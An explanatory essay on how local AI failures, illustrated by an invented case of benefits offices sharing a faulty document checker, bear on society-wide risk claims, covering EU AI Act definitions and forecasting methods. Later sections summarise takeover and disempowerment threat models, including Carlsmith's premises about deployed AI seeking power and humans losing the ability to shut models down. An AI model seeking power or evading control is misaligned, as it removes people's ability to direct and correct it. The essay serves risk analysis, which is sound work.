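# Reasoning about local AI failures when their society-wide consequences are uncertain

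## Local failures, their spread and society-wide harm

Testers can often describe exactly how an AI system fails. For example, a chatbot might invent a legal citation, or a document checker might reject a genuine payslip. The effect on society also depends on how many people rely on the system, who notices the mistake and how quickly someone corrects it. Forecasters often understand a fault in detail but know very little about these wider consequences. AI systems are in the same position when a user asks how dangerous a newly reported flaw is.

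Engineers distinguished local failures from their wider effects long before modern AI. The US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980) has analysts sort the effects of each failure into a "local effect" on the item that failed, an effect on the next level up, and an "end effect" on the whole piece of equipment. The standard excludes software, and its highest level is the equipment rather than society. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) take a similar approach to human extinction or permanent collapse. They argue that the initiating failure, its spread, the failure of safeguards and the loss of any realistic chance to recover each need their own explanation, since evidence for one step does not automatically support the whole pathway.

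### Forty benefits offices

An invented case makes the separation easier to see. Forty public benefits offices use the same AI model to check the documents that people send in to prove they qualify for payments. Tests show that the model wrongly rejects 3% of valid claims in one format, say payslips that claimants photograph with a phone. Two statements about the case will matter:

- F: the fault is present in the deployed version.
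- S: more than 10,000 valid claimants lose payments for over a month within a year.

S does not mention the model, so a payment that stops for any reason counts toward the 10,000, as long as the person had a right to it.

The offices are fictional, but their situation is close to real practice in the United States. From January 1, 2027, states must apply work requirements to many adults on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes (Tolbert, Diana and colleagues, 2026, *An Early Look at Policy Decisions as States Get Ready*). KFF Health News' *States Rush To Figure Out How To Enforce Trump's Medicaid Work Requirements* reports that six states plan to use AI to help, for example with document processing. In New Mexico, one of the closest real counterparts, officials intend to use AI tools to help verify pay stubs and other proof of eligibility, according to Kiowa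 County Press' *New Mexico one of handful of states using AI*. Blake, in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*, reports that Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have already invested in AI that analyses cases in SNAP, the food-assistance programme that serves roughly 36 million people.

### The terms

A *local failure* is a specified fault in an identified technical system, described without reference to its wider effects. One example is the model's tendency to reject valid phone photographs. A *local claim* is a statement about a local failure's existence, frequency or direct effects, such as "the model wrongly rejects 3% of valid claims in this format". Some authors use "proximate" instead of "local". F is also a local claim, but a very limited one, because it covers only the fault's existence.

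Computer scientists make finer distinctions. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, defines a fault as the cause of an error, an error as the part of a system's total state that may lead to a failure, and a failure as an event in which the service users receive departs from correct service. Many errors never cause a failure. "Local failure" is a looser term that covers a fault and its direct effects, which is precise enough for most discussions of AI.

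A *systemic claim* is a statement about harm to a society, market or set of institutions as a whole. S is an example, because it concerns what happens to claimants across the whole benefits system over a year, whatever becomes of any one file. (Regulators and researchers also use "systemic" in several rival senses.)

When a local failure leads to systemic harm, it usually does so through *propagation*, the passing of a failure's effects from one system, organisation or group to another. For example, a housing agency might see that a claimant's benefit has stopped and suspend her rent support as well. Avižienis and colleagues describe the general case, in which system B relies on a service from system A and a failure of A reaches B as an external fault.

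Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, give an example from a single product. An employee tells a company's mental health chatbot that he feels overwhelmed. A database supplies his recent messages about deadlines and late nights, another firm's software classifies the situation as a crisis, and his passing stress leads to a formal report. Neumann and Singh call any chain of interactions like this a "cascade." In a narrower sense, a cascade is propagation in which each affected part can cause further parts to fail. The narrower sense is more useful for judging how far a failure will spread.

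The forty offices also illustrate a *common cause*, a single source that makes many parts fail at once without the failure spreading between them. All forty have the fault because they installed the same model.

A *buffer* is anything that stops or slows propagation, such as a caseworker who rereads every rejected document before a payment stops. Some buffers are physical. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) points out that an attack on the devices that run a gas network poses a different systemic risk from attacks elsewhere, because gas remains in the pipes. Other buffers exist by accident. Avižienis and colleagues observe that it is hard to build a system with no redundancy at all, and that unplanned redundancy can keep an error from becoming a failure. Forecasters may overlook these accidental buffers because they may not appear on any organisation chart.

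The last concept is *conditional probability*, the probability of one thing given that another has happened. P(S|F) is the probability that more than 10,000 valid claimants lose payments for over a month, given that the fault is in the deployed version. A forecaster who is 98% sure of F might put P(S|F) at 5%, or might have no estimate she would defend. Her confidence in F does not determine P(S|F), and working out how to combine the two probabilities takes further steps.

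### What a test can settle now

A tester can check most of what matters about F this week. She can confirm which version of the model the offices run, feed it valid documents in the suspect format and count the rejections. If it rejects 30 out of 1,000, the true rejection rate is probably between about 2% and 4%, as long as the test documents resemble the ones claimants send. She can then run the same documents in another format to see whether the format is causing the rejections. The original tests may have used a copy of the model that differs from the deployed one, or the offices may convert photographs into another file type before the model sees them, but someone with access to the system can check both possibilities.

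No test of the model will settle S, because S also depends on how many claims arrive. Even if nobody corrected any rejections, the fault alone would cause 10,000 people to lose their payments only if the offices received more than 333,000 valid claims in that format within the year, or over 8,000 per office. With that many claims, the answer would still depend on people and procedures.

Staff are the first consideration, because someone has to decide whether the model's rejections are final or are notes for a caseworker. Michigan employees use an AI case-reading tool to help them review food-assistance cases line by line before the state pays benefits, according to Daily Press' *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026). An office that worked this way could catch many wrong rejections if its staff had time to check them.

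Appeals largely determine how long a loss lasts, and S counts only losses of more than a month. *'I just wanted to give up'* (Pradhan, Liss and Wells, 2026) describes Marie Noon, a Michigan woman who was eligible for Medicaid but was denied it in 2025 because of an error in the state's benefits system. The state reversed the mistake only after months of pushback. Noon, a former bank manager who is comfortable with technology, wanted to give up several times. One case cannot show how often this happens, but it shows that the same kind of error could leave a person without benefits for two days or half a year, depending on how the institution handles complaints.

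The more often claimants must submit documents, the more often they are exposed to the fault. KFF Health News reports that adults subject to the Medicaid work requirements will have to prove their status at least every six months, and that some states plan to check quarterly. A claimant who sends in four documents a year runs the 3% risk four times. Other agencies also hold records about the same people, and Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) warns that a small discrepancy, such as slightly different income figures on two aid applications, can remove people from programmes they are eligible for. If a rejected payslip leaves a wrong income figure on file, it could also affect the claimant's other benefits.

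Some of these facts can be measured today, such as an office's staffing and its past appeal times. Others, such as next year's caseload or the date someone fixes the model, depend on events that have not happened yet.

### Four combinations

F and S can each be true or false, and every pairing is possible.

People who hear about the 3% tend to imagine that the fault is present and the harm is wide. In that scenario, payments stop automatically when the model rejects a document, phone photographs are the most common format, and appeals take three months.

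If the model and the 3% stay the same but a caseworker checks each rejection within a week, the fault is still there, but S may well be false. Research on what safety scientists call high-reliability organisations supports this possibility. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) report in *Unsafe at any AUC* that such organisations can sometimes sustain strong safety performance with components they know to be unreliable, by actively managing the weaknesses. This isn't always possible, since it takes continuing work and money.

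People most easily forget the case where harm is widespread but the model has no fault. The model might read every document perfectly while thousands of eligible people miss a deadline or never receive a letter. Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub's *A Technical Guide for States to Reduce Procedural Terminations* (2026) forecasts that millions of people are likely to lose health coverage through the new Medicaid work requirements, and that millions more could lose it through red tape or administrative errors. A count modelled on S would include only those who lose coverage while still eligible. Kroll and colleagues make the general point that accidents can occur when no component has failed, because of how the components interact. A clean test of the model therefore rules out only one way S could happen.

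In the remaining case, the model works and the offices pay on time. Even then, "not S" does not rule out serious trouble for many people. S would be false even if 9,000 valid claimants lost their payments for two months.

The same separation appears in company filings. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents to the involved companies' filings with the US securities regulator. The filings disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of "system failures", where a system makes errors, breaks or comes under attack, but for only 2% of "social system harms", such as damage to the information ecosystem or democratic processes. One incident in the second group began when changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, which could have happened without any malfunction in the search engine. The law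 asks companies to disclose what matters to investors, so the gap does not measure what they know. Still, a reader who relied on these filings would learn far less about harm to society than about faults.

### The sociotechnical objection

Some scholars doubt that anyone can describe a failure without also describing society. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* that fairness and justice are properties of social and legal systems, such as criminal justice, and that calling software fair or unfair apart from its social context is a category error. They name five "abstraction traps" that designers fall into: leaving people out of the model of the system (framing), moving a tool to a setting it does not suit (portability), reducing a disputed idea to a formula (formalism), ignoring how a tool changes the people around it (ripple effect),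 and assuming that the answer must be technology (solutionism).

Their main example is a tool that scores defendants before trial. Its makers might guarantee that racial disparity will stay below some percentage at certain score thresholds. But judges follow the scores only some of the time, and perhaps less often for some groups, so the guarantee may not hold for their decisions about who is released or jailed. They also discuss how the setting determines which type of error is more serious. When software screens job applications, wrongly passing a weak candidate makes a little extra work for the employer, while wrongly rejecting a good one ends that person's chances. In criminal justice, wrongly labelling someone dangerous may be the worse mistake, because it keeps them locked up.

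Selbst and colleagues' argument about fairness also applies to failure. The description "wrongly rejects a valid claim" presupposes eligibility rules that a legislature wrote. If an office set the model to reject anything doubtful and had staff read every rejection, the 3% might be an expected result of a cautious design rather than a fault. Stanford FSI's *AI Could Ease Looming Medicaid Work-Requirement Rollout* notes that predictive tools will likely force states to choose between minimising wrongful removals and minimising the risk of penalties for keeping ineligible people enrolled. Some researchers include society in the definition of failure itself. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) quotes an account of "sociotechnical failure modes" that includes the ways in which "societal structures" bring risk or harm to people. Under that definition, something described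 without reference to harm would hardly count as a failure.

The reply is to accept the premise but keep the distinction. A local claim can name its setting: "under this year's eligibility rules, in offices where a rejection stands unless a caseworker reopens it, the model rejects 3% of valid claims in this format." That sentence is full of social facts, but it leaves open how many people will go without money for a month. Avižienis and colleagues expect this sort of statement from engineers, whose dependability requirements apply to "a given use environment". Kroll and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the critics, recommend assurance cases, documents in which an organisation makes "bounded claims" about safety and backs them with specified evidence. A well-written local claim also does what Selbst and colleagues themselves advise, which is to draw the boundary around at least one technical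 and one social element and to state the limits of the result clearly.

The reply works for the benefits offices only as long as conditions there stay the same, and they may not. Caseworkers who see thousands of the model's decisions may start to defer to it, and claimants may learn to avoid phone photographs. Selbst and colleagues warn about such ripple effects, through which people's responses to the model can change the 3% itself. The meaning of "valid" can also change. If a court reinterprets the eligibility rules, the model's error rate changes immediately, even though the software stays the same. Testers can date the claim and repeat the measurement, which helps with both problems but doesn't let them predict next year's rate.

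Local failures are harder to deal with when nobody can say which system has the fault. Neumann and Singh compare AI products that combine models, filters and databases from several suppliers to a "blended soup", which can taste wrong without any single ingredient being to blame. People may even disagree about the number of components, since an outside auditor may see a content-moderation service as one component while its provider sees four. If the forty offices had bought such a product, a tester could still report that the document-checking process as a whole rejects 3% of valid phone photographs, but she could not say which part of it is at fault.

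## What is meant by systemic risk from AI

Writers on AI use "systemic" for at least four processes that cause harm. Many separate harms can add up to a large total. Trouble can spread from one part of a system to another. One common cause can make many parts fail at the same time. And a society can slowly lose something it depends on, such as the ability to run its own institutions, without any fault triggering the loss. Each process calls for different evidence, so a forecaster who hears that a flaw is "systemic" needs to know which one the speaker means.

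### Four processes at the benefits offices

Added-up harm is the simplest. Suppose each of the forty offices receives 2,000 valid phone photographs of payslips a year. At a 3% error rate, the model wrongly rejects about 2,400 of the 80,000 photographs. No claimant's loss causes another's, and the total matters only because it is large. To estimate it, a forecaster needs the number of people exposed, the error rate, the typical loss and some assurance that no one has been counted twice. S is a count of this kind, although other processes could push the number of affected claimants past 10,000.

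Harm spreads when one rejection causes further failures. Rejected claimants file appeals, the appeals take up caseworkers' time, and payments to other people then run late, including some whose documents the model never processed. Counting wrong rejections won't reveal this spread. The forecaster needs evidence that one failure causes another, for example that late payments rose first in the offices with the longest appeal queues and fell again where an office hired temporary staff. Mathematical models of cascades can estimate how far failures will spread, but someone has to measure the links between them first.

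The offices' shared model is a common cause. Suppose any given model has a 10% chance of having the fault. If each office had bought a different model and the faults were independent, about four offices would have it on average, and there would be almost no chance of all forty having it. With one shared model, the average is still four, but there is a 10% chance that all forty offices have the fault and a 90% chance that none do. An inventory of which office runs which version, along with tests of whether the offices fail on the same documents, would help show whether they share a fault. Cutting the data links between offices could limit spread but would do nothing about a shared fault, which one software update could remove everywhere.

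In slow erosion, the model reads payslips more accurately than the staff did, so the offices stop training people to read them. Ten years later, nobody there can decide a claim without the software, and a claimant who disputes a decision has no one to argue with. F is false throughout, and S may be false too, since every valid claimant gets paid. A systemic claim about erosion would need different wording, perhaps that within ten years fewer than a quarter of the offices could process claims for a month without the model. Supporting that claim would take records over many years, a comparison with offices that never adopted the model, and some evidence about whether the lost skills could return, none of which can come from testing the model.

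Authors often mix these processes. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) mostly use "systemic" for erosion, such as the concentration of power or growing dependence on AI, and note that these risks don't require any single AI system to behave badly. But they also include cascading failures across connected infrastructure, which usually begin when something breaks.

### The definition in EU law

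The EU's AI Act, its main law on the technology, has a narrower definition. According to Article 3(65), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a systemic risk must meet three conditions:

- It is "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". General-purpose models can perform a wide range of tasks, and "high-impact" capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones.
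- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It can propagate "at scale across the value chain", the series of companies that turn a model into products.

Parts of this definition correspond to different processes. Reach mainly concerns added-up harm, since a model with more users can harm more people. The EU's Joint Research Centre, which has proposed a way to measure reach, notes that the Act assumes systemic risk increases with reach. The value-chain condition often describes a common cause, although it sounds like spread. If a hundred companies build products on one flawed model, all their products can inherit the flaw without passing anything to one another. Spread appears more clearly in the Act's explanatory notes, where the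 European Commission's *Recital 110* page includes the risk that one event sets off a chain reaction affecting up to an entire city.

Slow erosion of institutions fits the definition least well. It could count as harm to "society as a whole", but widespread use of ordinary models could erode an institution just as easily as use of the most advanced ones, and the definition's first condition would then exclude that erosion.

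A voluntary Code of Practice gives companies a way to comply with the Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code treats the three conditions as essential and lists six other characteristics as merely "contributing", among them speed, cascading effects and difficulty of reversal. A risk can therefore be systemic under the Code without any cascade. Companies that sign must consider four named risks:

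- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** a model makes attacks or accidents with such materials easier or more destructive.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence:** a model enables sophisticated cyberattacks on a large scale, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** someone uses a model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

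A chemical attack doesn't fit any of the four processes well. It could kill thousands of people in one place without spreading or involving a shared fault, so "systemic" here seems to mean little more than "severe". Cyberattacks on infrastructure can spread through the services that depend on it. In the Code, loss of control concerns a particular model, which could become a common cause if many organisations ran it. Manipulation is closest to erosion because it could undermine democratic processes, but the Code describes it as a deliberate strategy rather than an unplanned drift.

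If the forty offices were in the EU, the fault probably wouldn't count as a systemic risk even if S came true, because much weaker models also misread photographs and the risk is therefore not specific to the most advanced capabilities. The fault could still cause a "serious incident", which the Act defines broadly enough to include a malfunction that indirectly leads to a breach of legal duties protecting fundamental rights.

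The experts who led the drafting of the Code's chapter intended it to be narrow and assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to meet the obligations. They also warned that the Act's presumption for identifying these models, total training computation above 10²⁵ floating-point operations, could soon cover hundreds of models.

### Dimensions and levels of systemic risk

Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, object to a definition of systemic risk tied to the most advanced models. Such a definition could exclude a small AI system embedded in critical infrastructure and include an enormous model that few institutions rely on. They also see no reason why discrimination or false information should count as systemic only when a leading model produces it. In finance, where the concept developed, researchers look at how institutions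 interact. One of the most cited definitions, by Kaufman and Scott, contrasts breakdowns in an entire system with breakdowns in its individual parts.

Hacker and colleagues draw four dimensions of systemic risk from definitions in finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems, and all four apply to the benefits offices. The first is the scale and scope of the harm, which S partly measures. The second is whether the harm is collective, meaning that it exceeds the sum of individual losses, as it could if eligible people stopped applying because they no longer trusted the offices. The third is whether the harm is irreversible. An office can send a late payment, but it may not be able to undo an eviction. The fourth is complexity, which includes the links that let a rejected payslip affect someone's rent support in ways that are hard to predict.

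They also distinguish four levels at which systemic risk can arise. The table's last column matches each of their examples with the closest of the four processes.

| Level | Example from Hacker and colleagues | Closest process |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | A leading language model's biased outputs distort hiring, lending and content moderation | Common cause |
| Multiple models | Institutions use models with similar training data, which move together and make markets more volatile | Common cause, followed by spread |
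| Model and platform | Recommendation algorithms that pursue engagement create echo chambers | Slow erosion |
| Model and institution | Predictive policing carries old biases into decisions about where to send officers | Slow erosion |

The forty offices belong at two levels, because they share one model and have built it into a public institution. Levels describe where AI is used, so they don't determine how harm will develop. A model inside an institution might produce thousands of separate errors, a cascade of failures, or a gradual loss of expertise.

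Hacker and colleagues prefer the approach of the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Act lists categories of systemic risk, such as illegal content and damage to elections, without defining the term. Hacker and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that an open-ended list leaves its interpretation open to political pressure. They also cite Loi, Fabbri and Ferrario, who argue that different disciplines can legitimately model systemic risks in incompatible ways, and that neither regulators nor platforms have a principled method for choosing between them. A forecaster can avoid part of this problem by specifying the process and the outcome, as S does for the outcome, instead of asking whether a risk is "systemic".

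### Positions in the AI safety debate

Researchers concerned with the largest risks from AI disagree about how much local failures matter. Analysts used to sort AI risks into two groups. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* describes these as accidents, where systems behave in unintended ways, and misuse, where people use them maliciously. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) added a third group, structure. One of its examples, according to the summary published by the research organisation GovAI, is that AI could destabilise nuclear deterrence, which does not fit neatly into either of the first two groups.

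A local failure is most naturally classed as an accident. An analyst taking a structural view would instead examine the conditions in which people build and use the technology, such as competition that rewards speed over safety. At the benefits offices, the analyst might find that agencies bought the document checker without testing it because of a legal deadline. Fixing the 3% error rate would leave that pressure in place, and the next purchase could go wrong in a different way.

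*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two hypotheses about existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential. Under the decisive hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, causes the catastrophe. The accumulative hypothesis gives local failures a larger part. Smaller disruptions gradually weaken institutions, markets and trust until a modest shock spreads and causes an irreversible collapse.

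In the accumulative account, a wrong rejection matters if it reduces society's capacity to cope with the next problem. For example, an office that spends its emergency staff budget on appeals has less left for a flood or a recession. But reports of individual faults cannot show how close a society is to collapse. Kasirzadeh leaves estimating the critical thresholds to other work. Without those estimates, a long list of AI incidents is consistent with either a society that is growing more fragile or one that repairs the damage as it occurs.

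Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, divides a related argument into three claims. The first, HARMS, is that AI will cause several kinds of harm, such as cyberattacks, disinformation and unemployment. The second, INTERACTION, is that these harms together will be much worse than the sum of their separate effects. The third, CATASTROPHE, is that the combined harm will be large enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe. Bales argues only that each claim is plausible enough to deserve attention, and he deliberately concentrates on how things could go badly. He also assumes that no single actor comes to dominate the world, that change stays slow enough for humans to follow, and that AI agents do not pursue goals without limit.

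Separating the two claims helps because evidence for HARMS is much easier to find than evidence for INTERACTION. A thousand reports of faulty AI systems could support HARMS without showing that any two harms make each other worse. Bales also explains how accidents could become more serious even if AI makes fewer mistakes than people do. When complex, connected systems rely on AI, one failure might bring down the whole system instead of a single component. A benefits agency that relies on AI could therefore make fewer errors on average and still become more vulnerable to a system-wide failure.

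*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humanity could lose control of its future without any coordinated grab for power by AI systems. In its account, economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well today because people influence them deliberately, for example by voting, and because they depend on human labour and thought. Labour has received around 60% of US GDP for over a century, and workers spend their income on things they want. If AI replaced most human work, people would lose the less visible influence that this dependence gives them. Their deliberate influence could weaken too, since a government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to represent its citizens. Companies could then use their growing wealth to shape policy and culture in favour of further automation.

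Every AI system in this scenario could do exactly what its owner wants. Local failure reports are therefore very weak evidence of whether the process is under way, and a falling error rate might speed it up, because organisations hand over more work to systems they trust. Repairing models would not be enough to manage this risk. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) concludes that much of the work would have to happen downstream, in how society integrates AI and meets people's basic needs.

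*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the risks worse but omit feedback that would slow them. People who lose jobs or influence may organise, vote or refuse to use AI, and their resistance could redirect the process. The criticism is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask whether people would notice and coordinate. They answer that pressure in one area would weaken resistance in the others, which is possible but unproven. Researchers could help test this answer by studying when opposition has stopped or reversed an economically attractive technology, and whether institutions that hand decisions to AI ever take them back.

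Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to behave more like earlier technologies. In *AI as Normal Technology*, slides based on their joint paper and book project, Narayanan separates the invention of new AI methods from product development, early adoption and society's later adaptation. He stresses the large gap between models and products, and notes that evaluating a model does not show whether a product is useful. The same reasoning applies to faults. A dangerous error in a laboratory may never reach a product, or the product's designers may catch it. A model that passes every test may still fail in an office that uses it badly.

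Gradual adoption would give institutions more time to find local failures, but they might not use it. *AI is not normal technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes and misinformation. Someone could therefore accept their view of the future and still want the benefits offices to fix the document checker today. Erosion can also happen under slow adoption, because it needs no sudden change.

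### Why evidence for one step is not enough

Evidence for one step on a path to catastrophe does not automatically support the whole path. This principle, from Sienicki and Sienicki, applies to all of these positions and rests on four premises.

1. A path from an AI hazard to a permanent catastrophe involves several transitions. In their main example, a hazard has serious real-world effects, the effects spread widely, intervention fails, a civilisation-scale catastrophe follows, and attempts at preservation or recovery fail. Some paths skip or combine steps.
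2. Each transition depends on different conditions. Spread depends on which services rely on one another, for instance, while recovery depends on which people, knowledge and institutions survive.
3. Evidence about one transition leaves the others open. A 2010 study by Buldyrev and colleagues showed how failures can cascade through models of connected networks. Applying that result to real infrastructure requires evidence about actual dependencies and protections, and even a proven cascade would not show that humanity could never recover.
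4. A permanent outcome requires evidence beyond the severity of the damage. If a society has not recovered after twenty years, that does not establish that it never will.

The argument depends mainly on its third premise, and the word "automatically" in the conclusion is important. If a path requires every step, stronger evidence for the first step raises the probability of the whole path, as long as the other probabilities stay the same. Suppose the remaining steps have a combined probability of 1% once the first has happened. Raising the probability of the first step from 50% to 98% then raises the probability of the whole path from 0.5% to about 1%, which is nearly double but still unlikely. The new evidence could also lower the estimate, if news of the fault leads people to repair the system before anything spreads. The principle is therefore most convincing as a warning against treating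 proof of one step as proof of the rest.

Gradual disempowerment is a difficult test for this approach because there may be no initial failure to investigate. Sienicki and Sienicki accept this, and give it a separate sequence in which AI systems take over important decisions, people lose meaningful influence, and realistic ways of restoring it disappear. They also keep it separate in their probability formula:

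P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E and not C)

Here E is any of three permanent outcomes (extinction, irreversible collapse or disempowerment), C is a specified civilisation-scale catastrophe caused through AI, and Q is the probability of avoiding all three outcomes if C happens. The last term covers permanent outcomes without that catastrophe, including gradual disempowerment. Sienicki and Sienicki give no estimates, so the numbers in this example are invented. If P(C) is 2% and Q is 90%, the first term is 0.2%. If the last term is 0.5%, the total is 0.7%, and a forecaster who considered only sudden catastrophes would miss most of the risk.

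The principle still holds, because it applies to steps of any kind, whether or not the first is a failure. Evidence that companies are replacing workers with AI does not show that governments will stop representing citizens, and a decade of weak human influence does not show that the loss is permanent. Jedlička's examples of resistance matter at these points, where one step might not lead to the next.

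The steps are harder to separate in practice, however. No single event marks when delegation becomes a loss of influence. The economic, political and cultural changes that Kulveit and colleagues describe also reinforce one another, so a fall in labour's share of income could be evidence about several steps at once. Waiting for proof that the loss is permanent would be especially unwise, because by then nobody could restore the lost influence.

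Some of the conditions for recovery are easier to observe. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend keeping human expertise, independent infrastructure, workable alternatives and decision rights that let people challenge AI systems. A benefits agency could check several of these by turning off the model for a week and seeing whether its offices can still pay people on time.

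## How a local failure bears on a society-wide claim, as cause and as evidence

A local failure can matter to a systemic claim as a cause or as evidence. At the benefits offices, wrong rejections could cause some of the lost payments counted in S. If a tester had instead found the same fault in a demonstration copy that no office ever installed, that copy could not have stopped anyone's payments, but its failure might be evidence that other document checkers misread phone photographs. The two roles need different calculations, and a fault can be important in one and almost irrelevant in the other.

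### The fault as a cause

S can happen with the fault or without it. These possibilities don't overlap, so the probability of S is the sum of the two. The probability that F and S are both true is the probability of F multiplied by the probability of S given F, and the same reasoning applies when the fault is absent. Statisticians call the resulting formula the law of total probability:

P(S) = P(F) × P(S|F) + P(not F) × P(S|not F)

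Suppose a forecaster is 95% sure that the fault is in the deployed model. She knows little about staffing or appeals, so she gives P(S|F) a range of 1% to 30% rather than a single number. Without the fault, she gives S a probability of 0.5%, to allow for lost letters and other failures.

- Low estimate: 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.005 ≈ 0.01
- High estimate: 0.95 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.005 ≈ 0.29

The table shows what happens to P(S) as she becomes more confident about the fault and leaves her other estimates alone.

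| P(F) | Low estimate of P(S) | High estimate of P(S) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| 50% | 0.8% | 15.3% |
| 95% | 1.0% | 28.5% |
| 99% | 1.0% | 29.7% |

Early tests can change the forecast a great deal, because a forecaster who thinks the fault unlikely can rule out a high probability of S. Once she is 95% sure of the fault, more tests barely help to narrow the forecast, and going from 95% to 99% slightly widens the range for P(S). If she instead spent that week reading appeal records and narrowed P(S|F) to between 5% and 10%, P(S) would also lie between about 5% and 10%.

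The fault's contribution to the probability of S is the difference between the two conditional probabilities in the formula. If red tape alone gave S a probability of 28%, and the fault raised it to 30%, the fault would contribute 2 percentage points. Repairing the model would then achieve very little, although a forecaster who looked only at P(S|F) might think the fault was a serious threat. Even 2 points could be too high, because an agency that buys an untested document checker may also be the sort that sends letters to old addresses, and replacing the checker would not fix the letters.

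### Chains of steps

P(S|F) is hard to estimate all at once, so forecasters often divide it into *stages*. A stage is one step between a local failure and a society-wide outcome, with its own evidence and probability. The benefits offices example might have five stages: many claimants send phone photographs, caseworkers let the rejections stand, the rejections stop payments, appeals take more than a month, and nobody repairs the model before the total passes 10,000.

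If each of five steps has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. At 60% per step, it is about 8%. Lowering each estimate by 20 percentage points therefore divides the result by about four.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) contains the best-known chain of this kind in AI safety. It uses six premises to estimate the probability that AI systems would permanently take power from humanity by 2070.

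| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build very capable AI systems that make plans and understand how power works | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
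| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause, say, over $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 14% |
| The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5% |

Carlsmith called the 5% "highly-unstable", and in May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Under his original 2021 figures, if the first four premises came true, including the trillion dollars of damage, the probability of existential catastrophe would rise from 5% to 38% (0.40 × 0.95). Even then, humanity would be more likely than not to avoid the catastrophe.

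### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of extinction from AI, thinks that forecasts like this are usually too low. He named the problem the "multiple-stage fallacy" in a 2016 Facebook post. His example was a forecast from August 2015 by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to about 2%. Trump then passed the first four. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but the probability on prediction markets was 74%, and Trump won the nomination.

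Yudkowsky blames three habits. Forecasters multiply the probabilities of the steps without adjusting each one for the earlier steps having happened, and even those who know to adjust find it hard to imagine how much each surprise would change their minds. They forget that there may be other ways to reach the same outcome. They also prefer middling probabilities, so a sceptic can make almost anything look improbable by listing more stages.

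Ignoring earlier steps can produce a large error even when the estimate for each step is reasonable. Suppose a forecaster thinks the benefits agency is equally likely to be well run or badly run. Each of the five steps has a 90% chance of happening if the agency is badly run and a 30% chance if it is well run. She averages these to get 60% for every step, then multiplies the five estimates to get the 8% from before. The correct answer is the average of 0.9⁵ and 0.3⁵, or about 30%. Once the first step has happened, the agency is probably badly run, so the second step has a 75% chance. The chances of the remaining three, each assuming the earlier steps have happened, are 84%, 88% and 89%.

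In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares applies the objection to AI. He argues that someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each step will tend towards a probability of 1 in 64, or about 1.5%, for a six-step argument and 1 in 8 for a three-step one. Carlsmith's 5% estimate falls between these, so Soares suspects that it mostly reflects the method. Soares's own estimate of the chance of catastrophe was 77% with three premises and 69% with six, so the number of steps seems to have affected his answer even though he was on guard against the problem.

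He also points out that the argument can be reversed. For example, someone could argue that humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and researchers take it seriously. If they gave these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, they would conclude that humanity has a 22.5% chance of surviving. Whichever outcome depends on a long list of conditions tends to look unlikely.

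Carlsmith had accepted much of this before Soares wrote. His report lists similar biases and calls its estimate a lower bound, since AI systems could cause such a catastrophe even if one of his premises were false. But he adds that combining premises can hide how many things have to happen. He replies to Soares that some claims do need many separate conditions, such as the prediction that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. Where a hidden factor links several steps, he would make that factor a premise. For the benefits agency, this would mean first asking whether it is badly run. He also doubts the reversed argument, because humanity might survive without meeting all three conditions.

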